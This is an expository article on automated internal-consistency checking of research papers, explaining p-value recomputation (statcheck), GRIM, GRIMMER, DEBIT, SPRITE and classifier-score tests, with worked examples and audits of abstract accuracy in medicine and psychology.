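# Automated checking of research papers for internal consistency

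## What internal-consistency checking is and what it can show

Internal-consistency checking means looking for inconsistencies in a research paper, which are pairs of statements that cannot both be true. A paper usually states its main numbers several times, in the abstract, text, tables and figures, and many of those numbers constrain one another. For example, the group sizes in a trial must add up to the total number of participants, and a percentage must match the counts behind it. A reader can find an inconsistency without seeing the underlying data. A checker is software that looks for inconsistencies and reports possible errors, called flags, which someone still has to confirm.

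An invented paper will show the main kinds of inconsistency. It describes a trial of a phone app for insomnia, and its abstract runs:

> We randomised 80 adults with insomnia to a sleep app or a waiting list. After eight weeks, app users had gained 42 minutes more sleep per night than people on the waiting list.

The paper has one table:

| | App | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 40 |
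| Women | 23 | 21 |
| Men | 19 | 19 |
| Mean gain in sleep (minutes per night) | 31 | 7 |

And one sentence of results:

> The groups differed significantly in sleep gained, t(78) = 1.70, p = .03.

The gains in the table are 31 and 7 minutes, a difference of 24, while the abstract has 42. Rounding does not explain the gap. A printed 31 can stand for anything from 30.5 to 31.5 and a printed 7 for anything from 6.5 to 7.5 (their rounding intervals), so the true difference lies between 23 and 25. Someone probably swapped the digits while copying. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark that inserts errors into real papers to see whether AI reviewers notice them, includes a similar swap, in which −1.5 became −5.1 in an abstract while the body, table and figure kept values near −1.5. In another abstract, 14 dwarf galaxies became 140, though the paper's table still had 14 rows. Some of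 the inserted errors are much smaller, such as a ratio whose upper bound moved from 0.34 to 0.35. Errors like these also occur in ordinary writing. According to Samsonau (2026), whose paper *sciwrite-lint* describes an open-source checker, they usually arise when an AI-assisted edit changes a number in one place but not elsewhere, and the author no longer notices on rereading.

The app column of the table has a different fault. It lists 23 women and 19 men, which makes 42 people in a group of 40. Real trials contain the same kind of fault. In *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, Bolland, Avenell and Grey (2025) examined 929 baseline variables (facts about patients at the start of a trial, such as sex or smoking) that other researchers had extracted from 167 trials in spine journals. For 51 of the variables, the counts did not sum to the number of participants.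 In 40 of these cases the counts fell short of the total, which may only mean that some patients' data were missing. In the other 11 they exceeded it, which missing data cannot explain. One study, for example, had nine smokers and 38 non-smokers among 43 people. Percentages can also fail to add up. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted a sentence in which about 40% of a range was inadmissible and "the remaining 75%" acceptable.

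Checking the results sentence takes a little more arithmetic. The t statistic measures the difference between two groups relative to the uncertainty in that difference. The 78 is its degrees of freedom, here 80 participants minus two groups. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the app did nothing, and it can be calculated from t and the degrees of freedom. For t = 1.70 with 78 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about .09, so the printed .03 cannot be correct. Even a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, would give about .047. The error affects the conclusion because .03 is below .05, the usual threshold for calling a result significant, while .09 is above it. Nuijten and Polanin (2020) describe *statcheck*, a program that automates this recomputation.

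Arithmetic works best for catching miscopied numbers, totals that don't add up and statistics that are incompatible with others in the paper, but papers contain other kinds of inconsistency too. A chart can contradict its caption, or a sentence can describe a rise where the table shows a fall. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collects 384 inconsistencies from 353 papers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and sorts them into 15 categories according to the parts of the paper involved. The most common were mismatches between a figure and the text, and contradictions within a single figure. Arithmetic is little help with most of these, so finding them takes a person or a model that can read both text and images.

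### How it differs from other checks

Journals and researchers have several other ways of screening a paper, and each needs something that the paper's own statements do not supply.

Reference checking tests whether the cited works exist and whether they support what the paper claims about them. Both tests need bibliographic databases, and the second also needs the cited works. The company GPTZero used this kind of check to find fabricated citations in at least 53 papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, as Goldman reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (2026). In Samsonau's sciwrite-lint, the consistency checks on a manuscript run without a network connection, while the reference checks query outside databases and download the cited papers when possible.

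Plagiarism screening compares a paper's wording with a large collection of other documents. Image screening looks for duplicated or manipulated pictures, so it needs the image files and, to catch pictures reused from elsewhere, a library of published images. It is easily confused with checking a figure against its caption, which Samsonau treats separately. A caption that names the wrong axis of a graph makes a paper internally inconsistent, but a doctored photograph doesn't if its caption fits it.

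Re-running the analysis requires the authors' data and usually their code, which they may never have released. Replication requires a new study with new participants or new experiments. Project TIER's *Checking Robustness in 4 Steps* summarises a talk by the methodologist Michèle Nuijten, one of the developers of statcheck. It recommends first checking the internal consistency of the results, then reanalysing the data with the original method, then testing whether the result survives other reasonable choices of analysis, and only then replicating on a new sample. *Assessing and improving robustness of psychological research findings in four steps*, a chapter that makes the same case, points out that replications take time and money that are often scarce. It makes little sense to spend either on a finding whose reported numbers already contradict each other. A consistency check also works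 on a thirty-year-old paper that can no longer be reanalysed because its data have disappeared.

### What a failed check means, and what a passed one means

A real inconsistency proves that something in the paper is wrong. Few other ways of reading a paper give such a firm result, and this one needs no cooperation from the authors. But an inconsistency alone doesn't show which part is wrong. In the invented trial, the abstract and the table give different effect sizes. The 42 may be a slip for 24, or it may be the right answer from a final analysis that the table doesn't include. In the results sentence, either the p-value or the t may be wrong, since a t of 2.21 would have given exactly p = .03.

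Sometimes other numbers in a paper show which of two contradictory figures is wrong. The article by Bolland and colleagues gives 25 of the 51 mismatched variables as 45%, but 25 of 51 is 49%. Elsewhere, the article reports 522 p-values in total, of which 495 belong to variables whose counts add up and two to a special case. That leaves 25, so the count is right and the percentage is wrong. None of the article's conclusions depends on this error. Most contradictions can't be resolved this way, and many are about as harmless as this one.

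The cause of an inconsistency is even harder to determine. A typing error, an outdated draft and an invented dataset can all produce the same wrong total. Bolland and colleagues say that only an investigation can separate honest error from fraud, and they advise against inferring either from published numbers alone. They add that the cause matters little to readers, who mainly want to know whether they can rely on the paper. For the 11 totals that were too high, they could not rule out a mistake by the people who extracted the data from the trials. Every checker runs the same risk, because it has to read the numbers in a paper before testing them, and a misread digit looks just like an author's error until someone checks the original.

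Some flags are also matters of reporting rather than of error. Researchers who run many tests often correct for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. The enlarged p-value then no longer fits the t statistic printed beside it, and as Nuijten and Polanin note, statcheck flags it. If the paper explains the correction, its statements do not conflict and the flag is false. If the paper is silent, the reader has two numbers that do not belong together and no way of telling why. (The correction cannot excuse the invented trial, because multiplying makes a p-value larger and the printed .03 is too small.)

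Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. Numbers that agree may still come from a broken instrument or a biased sample, or be invented, and a careful fabricator will make sure the totals add up. A paper can also report a correctly calculated test that doesn't suit its data. Bolland and colleagues found 220 variables whose reported p-value they could reproduce with a chi-square test, a standard way of comparing counts between groups. In 44 of them the expected counts were too small for that test to be appropriate, but recomputing the p-value would have passed all 44.

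Agreement within a paper also doesn't show where a number came from. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined research whose experiments, analysis or write-up were largely done by AI systems, and traced its numbers back to the files those systems had left. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. If a paper repeats such a number in its abstract, table and text, comparing the three won't reveal the error.

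A clean result may also mean that the checker found nothing it could check. When Nuijten and Polanin ran statcheck on 402 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results), only 87 contained test results in the format it can read. A paper that reports fewer numbers has fewer places where an inconsistency could be found, so a count of inconsistencies can make vague papers look better than precise ones.

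### How to measure a checker

Suppose fifty papers contain 1,000 checkable numbers, of which 20 are wrong. A checker reads them all and raises 25 flags, 15 of which point to real errors.

Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, here 15 of 25, or 60%. The false-flag share is the remaining 10 of 25, or 40%. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%.

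It is easy to inflate either precision or recall alone, and neither can be calculated from the other. A checker that flagged only the most blatant of the 20 errors in the fifty papers would have 100% precision but miss the other 19. One that flagged all 1,000 numbers would have 100% recall but only 2% precision. An author deciding whether to use a checker needs to know its precision, to judge how much of the output will be wasted effort, while an editor deciding whether to trust a clean report needs to know how much the checker misses, which recall measures.

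The false-flag share is one minus the precision. It is worth stating separately because some papers call it the "false-positive rate", a term statistics textbooks use for the share of correct items that get flagged. In the example, the checker flags 10 of the 980 correct numbers, so its "false-positive rate" is either about 1% or 40%, depending on the definition. Since most numbers in most papers are right, the textbook rate will nearly always look reassuring, even when a large part of the flags are wrong.

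Recall is harder to measure than precision. To measure precision, someone has to judge every flag, and judges can disagree, as they might over an unexplained correction to a p-value. Measuring recall requires a list of every error in the papers, including those no checker has found, and nobody has that list for ordinary published papers. Researchers instead plant errors themselves or use errors already documented in reviews, corrections or retractions, so the recall they measure covers only those errors.

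### Why the question has grown

Monthly submissions to arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before peer review, nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) gives these figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement that each person may submit only two new papers a month. The limit took effect on 1 October, but that month brought 42,152 submissions, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools. Contaldi (2026) found that growth accelerated between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after the release of models that can work for long stretches on their own, and that papers outside computer science have since run 17% above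 their earlier trend. This timing is consistent with Boboris's explanation but does not prove it. Contaldi's paper is itself an example of AI-assisted research, since an AI model gathered the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under the author's direction.

AI now also helps write most papers in some fields. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated from shifts in vocabulary that 89% of open-access biomedical papers in December 2025 were written with some help from a language model. For Results sections, which contain most of the numbers, the estimate was 58%. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) gives an estimate of about 87% for astronomy papers in the first half of 2026. These estimates include papers that used AI only for light editing.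 Deeper involvement is less common but rising. Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Even light editing by a language model can make a paper inconsistent, because the model can change a number in a paragraph without changing it in the table. Samsonau cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which leading models corrupted an average of 25% of the content of documents over long chains of edits. Software can read papers as fast as they now arrive, but people still have to judge what it finds. At October's volume, a checker that raised one false flag per paper would leave arXiv with 42,152 false flags to dismiss in a month.

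## Arithmetic tests that show reported numbers cannot all be right

The simplest consistency checks use only arithmetic. Each one uses some of the numbers in a paper to calculate which values the others could have, and the paper fails if its reported values are not among them. Researchers have built such tests for p-values, for averages of whole-number answers, and for scores of how well a machine-learning model sorts items into two classes.

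### Recomputing p-values

In the invented insomnia trial, t(78) = 1.70 was inconsistent with p = .03. The program statcheck runs the same check on every test result it can find in a paper. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes the program's four steps.

First, statcheck turns a PDF or web page into plain text. This step loses some results because certain publishers print signs such as "<" and "=" as images, which the conversion from PDF drops.

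Second, it searches the text for strings of characters that fit a fixed pattern based on American Psychological Association (APA) style. This style gives the name of the statistic, its degrees of freedom in brackets, its value and the p-value, as in t(37) = −4.93, p < .001. The program recognises t, F, chi-square and Z statistics and correlations (r). Nuijten and Polanin describe a later version that also reads Q, a test common in meta-analyses.

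Third, it recomputes the p-value. For a t statistic, this is the probability of a value at least as far from zero in either direction. For F and chi-square, it is the probability of a value at least as large. To test a correlation r, it first converts r to a t statistic using t = r × √(df / (1 − r²)), where df is the degrees of freedom.

Fourth, it compares the recomputed p-value with the printed one. Two test strings from Böschen's (2024) critique of the program, *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, show two possible outcomes. For r(12) = .34, p = .56, the formula gives t = 1.25 and a p-value of .23. The printed value is wrong, but neither value is significant. For F(1, 23) = 4.5, p = .23, the recomputed p-value is .045, so a result printed as non-significant is significant at the usual .05 threshold. The statcheck papers call this kind of decision error a "gross inconsistency".

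The comparison has to allow for rounding. Nuijten and colleagues give the example t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. A t of exactly 2.0 has a p-value of .055, which seems to contradict the reported result. But a t reported as 2.0 could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from .0613 down to .0498. The result passes statcheck because some of those values are below .05. Reporting more decimals makes the check stricter. If the paper had reported t = 2.00, the interval would have been a tenth as wide and the result would have failed.

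One-tailed tests are harder to check. Suppose a paper reports t(28) = 1.90, p < .05. The two-tailed p-value is about .068, and any t between 1.895 and 1.905 gives at least .067, so rounding can't explain the mismatch. A one-tailed test would halve the p-value to about .034. Either test can be legitimate, and the printed result alone doesn't show which one was meant. The program first assumes the test was two-tailed. If the reported p-value doesn't fit, the program searches the whole article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional", and passes the result if one of these words appears anywhere and the one-tailed p-value fits. A single one-tailed test in an article can therefore lead the program to miss an error in another test. The program also flags correct one-tailed results if the article never says that the test was one-tailed.

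Other rules are conventions. The 2015 version counts "p = .05" as a claim of significance, because Nuijten and colleagues inspected 236 such cases and found that the authors had treated 94.3% of them as significant. It also marks "p = .000" as an error, even when the authors had only rounded a tiny number, because a p-value cannot be exactly zero.

Corrections other than multiplying p-values can also produce false flags. When the same people are measured several times, a common correction reduces the degrees of freedom. Nuijten and Polanin warn that statcheck will flag a result if authors print the reduced degrees of freedom with the uncorrected statistic and p-value. They advise printing the fully corrected result. For multiple tests, they suggest leaving the p-values alone and dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Böschen points out that statcheck passes results that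 should have been corrected for multiple tests but weren't, because the uncorrected numbers agree with one another.

His main complaint, though, is that the program cannot read some results. It missed those with a semicolon in place of the comma, two spaces after the comma, degrees of freedom in square brackets, or degrees of freedom above a thousand written as 1,234. It also skips most results in tables and, as Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge, any result with an effect size between the statistic and the p-value. Some typing errors go unflagged for the same reason. For example, a result containing a number with two decimal points no longer fits the pattern, so the program leaves it out of the output.

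Böschen also tested the program on 52 made-up results, each labelled with a different upper- or lower-case letter, such as A(12) = .3, p < .05. The program detected 46 of them and treated 43 as chi-square tests. Nobody reports a statistic called A, so we can infer little from this count about how often the error matters in practice. But the program also mistook R², a common measure of how well a model fits, for chi-square, and a real paper could well report R² with degrees of freedom and a p-value.

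Böschen's conclusion that nobody should use statcheck goes further than his evidence. He shows that the program misses many formats, but his test strings do not show how often those formats occur, and statcheck still correctly recomputes results reported in strict APA style. Users can check for missed results by looking at the list of those statcheck extracted. Nuijten and colleagues found that it read about two thirds of the results identified in a search by hand.

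### Means of whole-number answers

Many papers report a mean and a sample size without a test statistic. If the mean comes from whole-number answers, it can still be checked with GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), a test that Nick Brown and James Heathers devised. The sum of whole numbers is a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by the sample size.

Suppose 28 people rate their sleep in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 5.19. Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, describes how to check whether this mean is possible. Multiplying it by the sample size gives 145.32, which rounds to 145, the most likely sum of the answers. Dividing 145 by 28 gives 5.18 to two decimals, and the next possible sum, 146, gives 5.21, so no set of 28 whole-number answers has a mean that rounds to 5.19.

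The rounding interval leads to the same result and shows more clearly when the test works. For a printed mean m, a sample of n people and a rounding error of at most ε, there must be a whole number T, the sum of the answers, with

n × (m − ε) ≤ T ≤ n × (m + ε).

Here ε is 0.005, so T would have to lie between 145.18 and 145.46, but no whole number does. The width of this range is 2εn, or n/100 for means reported to two decimals. With 100 or more people, the range always contains a whole number, so every mean passes.

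The test catches fewer errors as the sample size approaches that limit. A mean of whole numbers from 28 people can have only 28 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings, so a wrong ending chosen at random would fail about 72% of the time. With 90 people, 90 endings are possible, and the test would miss about nine in ten such errors. If the mean is reported to one decimal, the test works only for samples of nine or fewer; with three decimals, it works for samples of up to 999. GRIM checks only the fractional part of the mean, so it also misses any error in the whole-number part, such as 5.18 misprinted as 4.18.

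Questionnaires often average each person's answers to several questions, which weakens the test in the same way as a larger sample. If each of the 28 people had answered four questions, the mean would rest on 112 whole numbers. A sum of 581 would then give 5.1875, which rounds to 5.19, the mean that was impossible with one question per person. Anyone running GRIM therefore needs to know how many questions were averaged as well as how many people answered.

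### Standard deviations and reconstructed samples

Most papers that report a mean also report a standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the answers spread around the mean. Whole-number answers limit the possible SDs too. Anaya discovered this by having a computer list the possible variances (the variance is the square of the SD) for samples of up to 99 people. For five people, the smallest are 0, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.4. In samples of five or more, the decimal parts repeat in a regular pattern as the variances grow. Each variance is also possible only with certain means. For example, if the variance for five people is rounded to 0.2, the exact value must be 0.16 or 0.24, and neither is possible with a mean of 1.0.

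His test, GRIMMER, first applies GRIM to the mean. It then looks for a possible variance that matches the printed SD, and finally checks whether that variance can occur with that mean. Anaya did not derive the patterns from the formula for the variance, but a little algebra gives an equivalent test. The squares of whole numbers are whole numbers, so their sum, Q, must be one as well. For a sample with standard deviation s,

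Q = (n − 1) × s² + T² / n.

Q and T must also be both odd or both even, because squaring a whole number never changes whether it is odd or even.

A mean of 5.18 and an SD of 1.20 cannot both be right for a set of 28 whole-number ratings. The mean passes GRIM, since ratings that sum to T = 145 give 5.18 after rounding. The SD could be anywhere from 1.195 to 1.205 before rounding, which puts the sum of the squared ratings, Q, between 789.45 and 790.10. The only whole number in that range is 790, which is even. But a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so Q must be odd when T is odd, and the reported SD is impossible. The nearest possible values are 1.19 and 1.22.

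GRIMMER has the same sample-size limits as GRIM, and it also weakens as the SD grows. Because the SD is the square root of the variance, possible SDs get closer together as they increase, until the printed decimals can no longer distinguish them.

For yes-or-no data the restriction is much tighter. If researchers code men as 0 and women as 1, the mean is the share of women, and it fixes the SD completely:

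SD = √( n/(n − 1) × m × (1 − m) ).

The test built on this formula is called DEBIT, for descriptive binary test. *DEBIT*, a documentation page for the R statistics package scrutiny, gives an example with 20 people, a mean of 0.35 and an SD of 0.18. The formula gives an SD of 0.49, so the reported values conflict. The test has no upper limit on sample size, but it applies to few papers because authors seldom report an SD for a yes-or-no variable. Heathers, who devised it with Brown, calls it obscure and less useful than other tests.

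GRIM and GRIMMER ignore the minimum and maximum of the scale. For example, a mean of 4.50 with an SD of 1.72 from ten people passes both tests, because the answers might have been 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 7. But that SD is impossible on a 1-to-5 scale, where the largest SD for ten answers with a mean of 4.50 is 1.27, from one 1, one 4 and eight 5s.

SPRITE catches cases like this by trying to rebuild the data. *Recovering data from summary statistics*, by Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, explains that the user enters the mean, SD, sample size and range of the scale. The program makes up a sample with the right mean, then repeatedly raises one answer and lowers another, which keeps the mean unchanged and moves the SD towards its target. Suppose the target is a mean of 3.00 and an SD of 1.15 for ten people on a 1-to-5 scale. The program starts from two 2s, six 3s and two 4s, which have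 an SD of 0.67. Changing a 4 to a 5 and a 2 to a 1 brings the SD to 1.05. Changing one 3 to a 4 and another to a 2 brings it to 1.15, and the search ends.

The sample SPRITE finds may not be the real one, since many samples can share a mean and an SD. SPRITE can produce several of them, and they sometimes show that an ordinary-looking mean and SD require a very odd set of answers, such as almost everyone at one end of the scale. Such a result is a reason to ask for the data, but it doesn't prove an error. SPRITE can also handle samples in the thousands, which are far too large for GRIM.

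SPRITE's search is partly random and stops after a set number of attempts, so failing to find a sample does not prove that none exists. Heathers and colleagues say that SPRITE almost always finds a solution if there is one, and that some versions return the closest sample they reached, which helps distinguish a rounding error from a value far outside the possible range. The 4.50 example needs no search, because calculating the widest possible spread is enough to show whether the reported numbers are possible.

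### Scores of a classifier

Machine-learning papers often report neither p-values nor means of answers. They report scores for a classifier, a model that sorts items into two classes, such as scans with a tumour (positives) and scans without one (negatives). All the scores come from the confusion matrix, which holds four counts: true positives (tp), true negatives (tn), false positives and false negatives. Authors rarely print it. But if a paper gives the number of positives, P, and of negatives, N, only two of the four counts are free to vary, because the false negatives are P − tp and the false positives are N − tn. The common scores then become formulas in tp and tn:

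| Score | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all items classified correctly | (tp + tn) / (P + N) |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of positives classified correctly | tp / P |
| Specificity | Share of negatives classified correctly | tn / N |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of items labelled negative that are negative | tn / (P + tn − tp) |
| F1 | A combined measure of precision and recall | 2tp / (P + N + tp − tn) |

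Three or more scores that depend on the same two whole numbers can easily conflict. In *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, Fazekas and Kovács (2023) treat scores from a test set of P positives and N negatives as consistent if there is a whole number of true positives, tp, from 0 to P and a whole number of true negatives, tn, from 0 to N that together give every score to within ε of its printed value. For scores printed to four decimals, ε is 0.00005 with ordinary rounding and 0.0001 if the scores might have been truncated or always rounded up.

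They also wrote mlscorecheck, a Python package that applies the condition. Unlike statcheck, it does not read papers, so the user enters the scores and a description of the experiment. *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) gives an example in which a classifier gets 81 of 100 positives and 850 of 1,000 negatives right. Its accuracy is 0.8464, its sensitivity 0.81 and its F1 0.4894, and the test passes. If accuracy is changed to 0.8474, the test fails. That accuracy is impossible whatever the other scores are, because a value between 0.8473 and 0.8475 would require between 932.03 and 932.25 correct answers out of 1,100, and there is no whole number in that range. This is the same check as the GRIM test, since accuracy here is the mean of 1,100 zeros and ones.

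Readers can spot some conflicts without a computer. For example, accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of positives and negatives, so it must lie between them.

In other cases each score is possible by itself and only the combination is not. Fazekas and Kovács give an example with 1,000 positives and 6,000 negatives, an NPV of 0.9401 and an F1 of 0.4004, with ε set at 0.0001. Trying every pair of tp and tn would mean about six million calculations. That is manageable here, but hopeless for a dataset with millions of items. Their faster method goes through the possible values of tp one at a time. For each it turns every formula around to give tn, and inserts both ends of the score's rounding interval. F1, for example, becomes

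tn = P + N + tp − 2tp / F1.

Each score then yields a range for tn. If the ranges overlap at a whole number between 0 and N, the scores are consistent and the search stops. If no value of tp produces such an overlap, they are not. The whole search takes at most 1,001 rounds, one for each tp from 0 to 1,000. (When there are fewer negatives than positives, the program goes through tn instead.)

At tp = 743 the ranges are as follows:

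| Printed score | Range for tn | Whole numbers in the range |
|---|---|---|
| NPV 0.9401 | 4,026.3 to 4,040.7 | 4,027 to 4,040 |
| F1 0.4004 | 4,030.8 to 4,032.6 | 4,031 and 4,032 |
| Accuracy 0.6821 | 4,031.0 to 4,032.4 | 4,031 and 4,032 |
| Accuracy 0.6801 | 4,017.0 to 4,018.4 | 4,017 and 4,018 |

With an accuracy of 0.6821, two confusion matrices fit all three scores, one with 743 true positives and 4,031 true negatives and the other with 743 and 4,032. Fazekas and Kovács report the same two. With ordinary rounding, only the matrix with 4,032 true negatives fits, because the other has an F1 of 0.4003.

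A machine-readable copy of their paper, however, gives the accuracy as 0.6801, and no confusion matrix fits both that value and the other reported metrics. The nearest candidate, with 748 true positives and 4,012 true negatives, matches the accuracy and the F1 but has an NPV of 0.9409. The two matrices in the paper have accuracies of 0.6820 and 0.6821, and 0.6821 is the only four-decimal accuracy that allows both, so the authors almost certainly used that value. Only the original page can show whether someone typed a 0 for a 2 or software misread the digit while converting the page to text.

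The search also needs its last step, the limit on tn. Fazekas and Kovács show how the ranges work with an example of 40 positives, 70 negatives, an accuracy of 0.927 and tp = 30, which would require tn to be 72. This exceeds the number of negatives, so the full test would reject tp = 30 and try another value.

An earlier technique, DConfusion, also infers features of the confusion matrix from reported scores, but it handles a narrower set of scores, used in research on predicting software faults. Fazekas and Kovács object that it ignores averaging and does not carry rounding errors through the calculation, so it can raise false alarms. Their own tool competes with DConfusion, but the example above shows how ignoring rounding could cause a false alarm. If the F1 were exactly 0.4004, tp = 743 would require 4,031.7 true negatives, and a valid result would look impossible.

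The test covers 20 scores but not AUC, a popular measure of how well a model ranks items, because AUC is not calculated from a single confusion matrix. The test also needs reasonably precise scores. For example, about 70 different totals of correct answers out of 7,000 round to an accuracy of 0.68, so the test is unlikely to find an inconsistency if a paper reports nothing else.

### Scores averaged over several test sets

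Many papers test a classifier by cross-validation instead of on one fixed set of items. Researchers divide the data into several parts, called folds, train the model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. This produces a confusion matrix for each fold. Researchers can then add up the counts from all folds and compute each score once, or compute the score for each fold and average the results.

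If the scores were computed from counts summed over all cross-validation folds, the test for a single confusion matrix still works, using the total numbers of positives and negatives. If the scores were computed for each fold and then averaged, each fold has its own unknown numbers of true positives and true negatives. Five folds with ten positives and ten negatives each allow more than ten billion combinations, too many to try one by one.

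For these cases Fazekas and Kovács use an integer programme, which is a set of linear conditions on unknown whole numbers. A standard solver either finds numbers that satisfy all the conditions or establishes that none exist. With k folds, where fold i has Pᵢ positives and Nᵢ negatives, the conditions are:

- the sum of tpᵢ / Pᵢ over all folds, divided by k, lies within ε of the printed sensitivity;
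- the sum of tnᵢ / Nᵢ, divided by k, lies within ε of the printed specificity;
- the sum of (tpᵢ + tnᵢ) / (Pᵢ + Nᵢ), divided by k, lies within ε of the printed accuracy;
- every tpᵢ is a whole number from 0 to Pᵢ, and every tnᵢ a whole number from 0 to Nᵢ.

The test can include balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, in the same way. It cannot include F1 or NPV, because their formulas have unknowns in the denominator, which would make the conditions nonlinear. If a paper also reports the lowest and highest accuracy among the folds, this range adds a condition for each fold and makes the test stricter.

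Their example has five folds, each with 100 or 101 positives and 200 or 201 negatives. An average sensitivity of 0.7391 and an average specificity of 0.8741 are consistent with an average accuracy of 0.8290, but not with 0.8280. A hand calculation confirms this. The folds are so similar in make-up that which of them contain the errors hardly affects the average accuracy. With those sensitivity and specificity values, the lowest possible average accuracy is about 0.82828, while a printed 0.8280 allows at most 0.8281.

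The integer programme needs the number of positives and negatives in every fold, which papers seldom give. If the folds are stratified, which keeps the mix of positives and negatives as even as possible, the overall totals can be enough to work out the counts in each fold. Otherwise, mlscorecheck can test every possible division. There are 673 ways to divide 30 positives and 300 negatives into five folds, and the scores are inconsistent only if they fail the test for all 673. As datasets grow, there are soon too many divisions to check.

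### What "certain" means

Fazekas and Kovács say that any inconsistency their tests find is certain, because the tests involve no probability. A statistical test with a .05 threshold, by contrast, will raise a false alarm in up to one in twenty cases where nothing is wrong. GRIM, GRIMMER and DEBIT offer the same certainty as Fazekas and Kovács's tests. SPRITE and statcheck do not, because SPRITE's search can miss a solution and statcheck has to infer from a few words whether a test was one-tailed. But even the certain tests prove only that the reported numbers could not have come from the experiment the tester assumed, so either a printed number or that assumption is wrong.

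It is easy to assume the wrong sample size or formula, and a correct number can then look impossible. The mean of 5.19 was impossible for 28 people, but if one of them had skipped the question, 27 answers adding up to 140 would give that mean after rounding. The SD of 1.20 was impossible under the usual formula, which divides by n − 1, but it is possible if the formula divides by n, as some researchers do.

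Averaging can mislead a tester in the same way. Fazekas and Kovács compute F1 for their five folds and get 0.7443 by averaging the scores but 0.7427 by adding up the counts. Accuracy is 0.8290 either way. An author who averaged and correctly reported an accuracy of 0.8290, a sensitivity of 0.7391 and an F1 of 0.7443 would fail a test that assumed the counts had been added up. If a paper does not say which method it used, Fazekas and Kovács recommend testing both and reporting an inconsistency only if both fail. This is not fully possible when F1 is among the scores, because the integer programme cannot handle F1.

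When a test fails because it assumed the wrong experimental setup, the failure can still help show how the experiment was run. In one study predicting premature births, the reported scores were impossible with the 38 positive cases in the original data but possible with 244, which suggested that the researchers had tested their model partly on artificial copies of those 38 cases.

Valid scores can fail a test that tries every usual setup if the paper used an unusual one. Fazekas and Kovács found another paper whose scores failed until they noticed that its "sensitivity" was the average of the sensitivities for the two classes, weighted by class size, which equals accuracy. The scores were consistent under this definition, but they were not comparable with the sensitivities in other papers.

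## How often papers in psychology and medicine disagree with themselves

Researchers have been auditing papers in medicine and psychology since the 1990s. An audit applies one check to many published papers to estimate how common an error is. The estimates range from a few per cent to more than 80%, mainly because the audits count different things. Some count papers with at least one error, some count individual numbers, and some treat anything missing from an abstract as an error.

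### Abstracts compared with their articles

In *Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles*, Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999) checked by hand the abstracts of 44 articles from each of six prominent medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The articles were published in 1996 and 1997. An examiner compared each item in an abstract with the article's text, tables and figures. They classed an abstract as deficient if it contained a number that differed from the one in the article or did not appear there. They did not count correct rounding as a difference.

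Of the 264 abstracts, 104 (39%) were deficient. The share ranged from 18% in one journal to 68% in another. But only 75 abstracts (28% of the total) contradicted their article. The other 29 contained information missing from the article, which is a fault but not an inconsistency. A second examiner rechecked 42 of the abstracts and reached the same verdict on 38.

Many of the discrepancies were trivial. One abstract described "42 consecutive patients" where the article had 44, of whom 42 agreed to take part. Others mattered more, such as a 15-year survival rate of 48% in an abstract and 58% in the text. Pitkin and colleagues do not count how many were that serious. They had already tried to remedy the problem by sending authors specific instructions about the accuracy of the abstract when asking for a revision, but this did not work.

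Psychology abstracts did better on the same two criteria. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2002 survey by Harris and colleagues, which found that 13% of abstracts were deficient among 400 articles from eight psychology journals. One possible reason for the difference is that medical abstracts contain more numbers. Pitkin and colleagues similarly suggest that abstracts with fixed headings tend to be more informative and so may leave more room for error.

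A wider definition of "deficient" gives a higher rate. *Accuracy of abstracts for original research articles in pharmacy journals* (2004) examined 243 abstracts and found an omission or inaccuracy in 33.3% of them. It classed 60.5% as deficient because it also counted abstracts that broke the journal's instructions or placed information differently from the article. But 60.5% looks too high. According to Li and colleagues, those two extra faults affected 5% and 14% of the abstracts. Even with no overlap, the three groups add up to only about 52%, so at least one of the four figures is wrong or mislabelled.

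Reviews that pool such studies are even harder to interpret. Li and colleagues collected 17 studies and reported a median inconsistency of 39%, but only six of the studies compared an abstract with the article it was printed with. The other 11 compared conference abstracts with articles published later. A study may recruit more patients after the conference, so the two sample sizes can differ without either being wrong.

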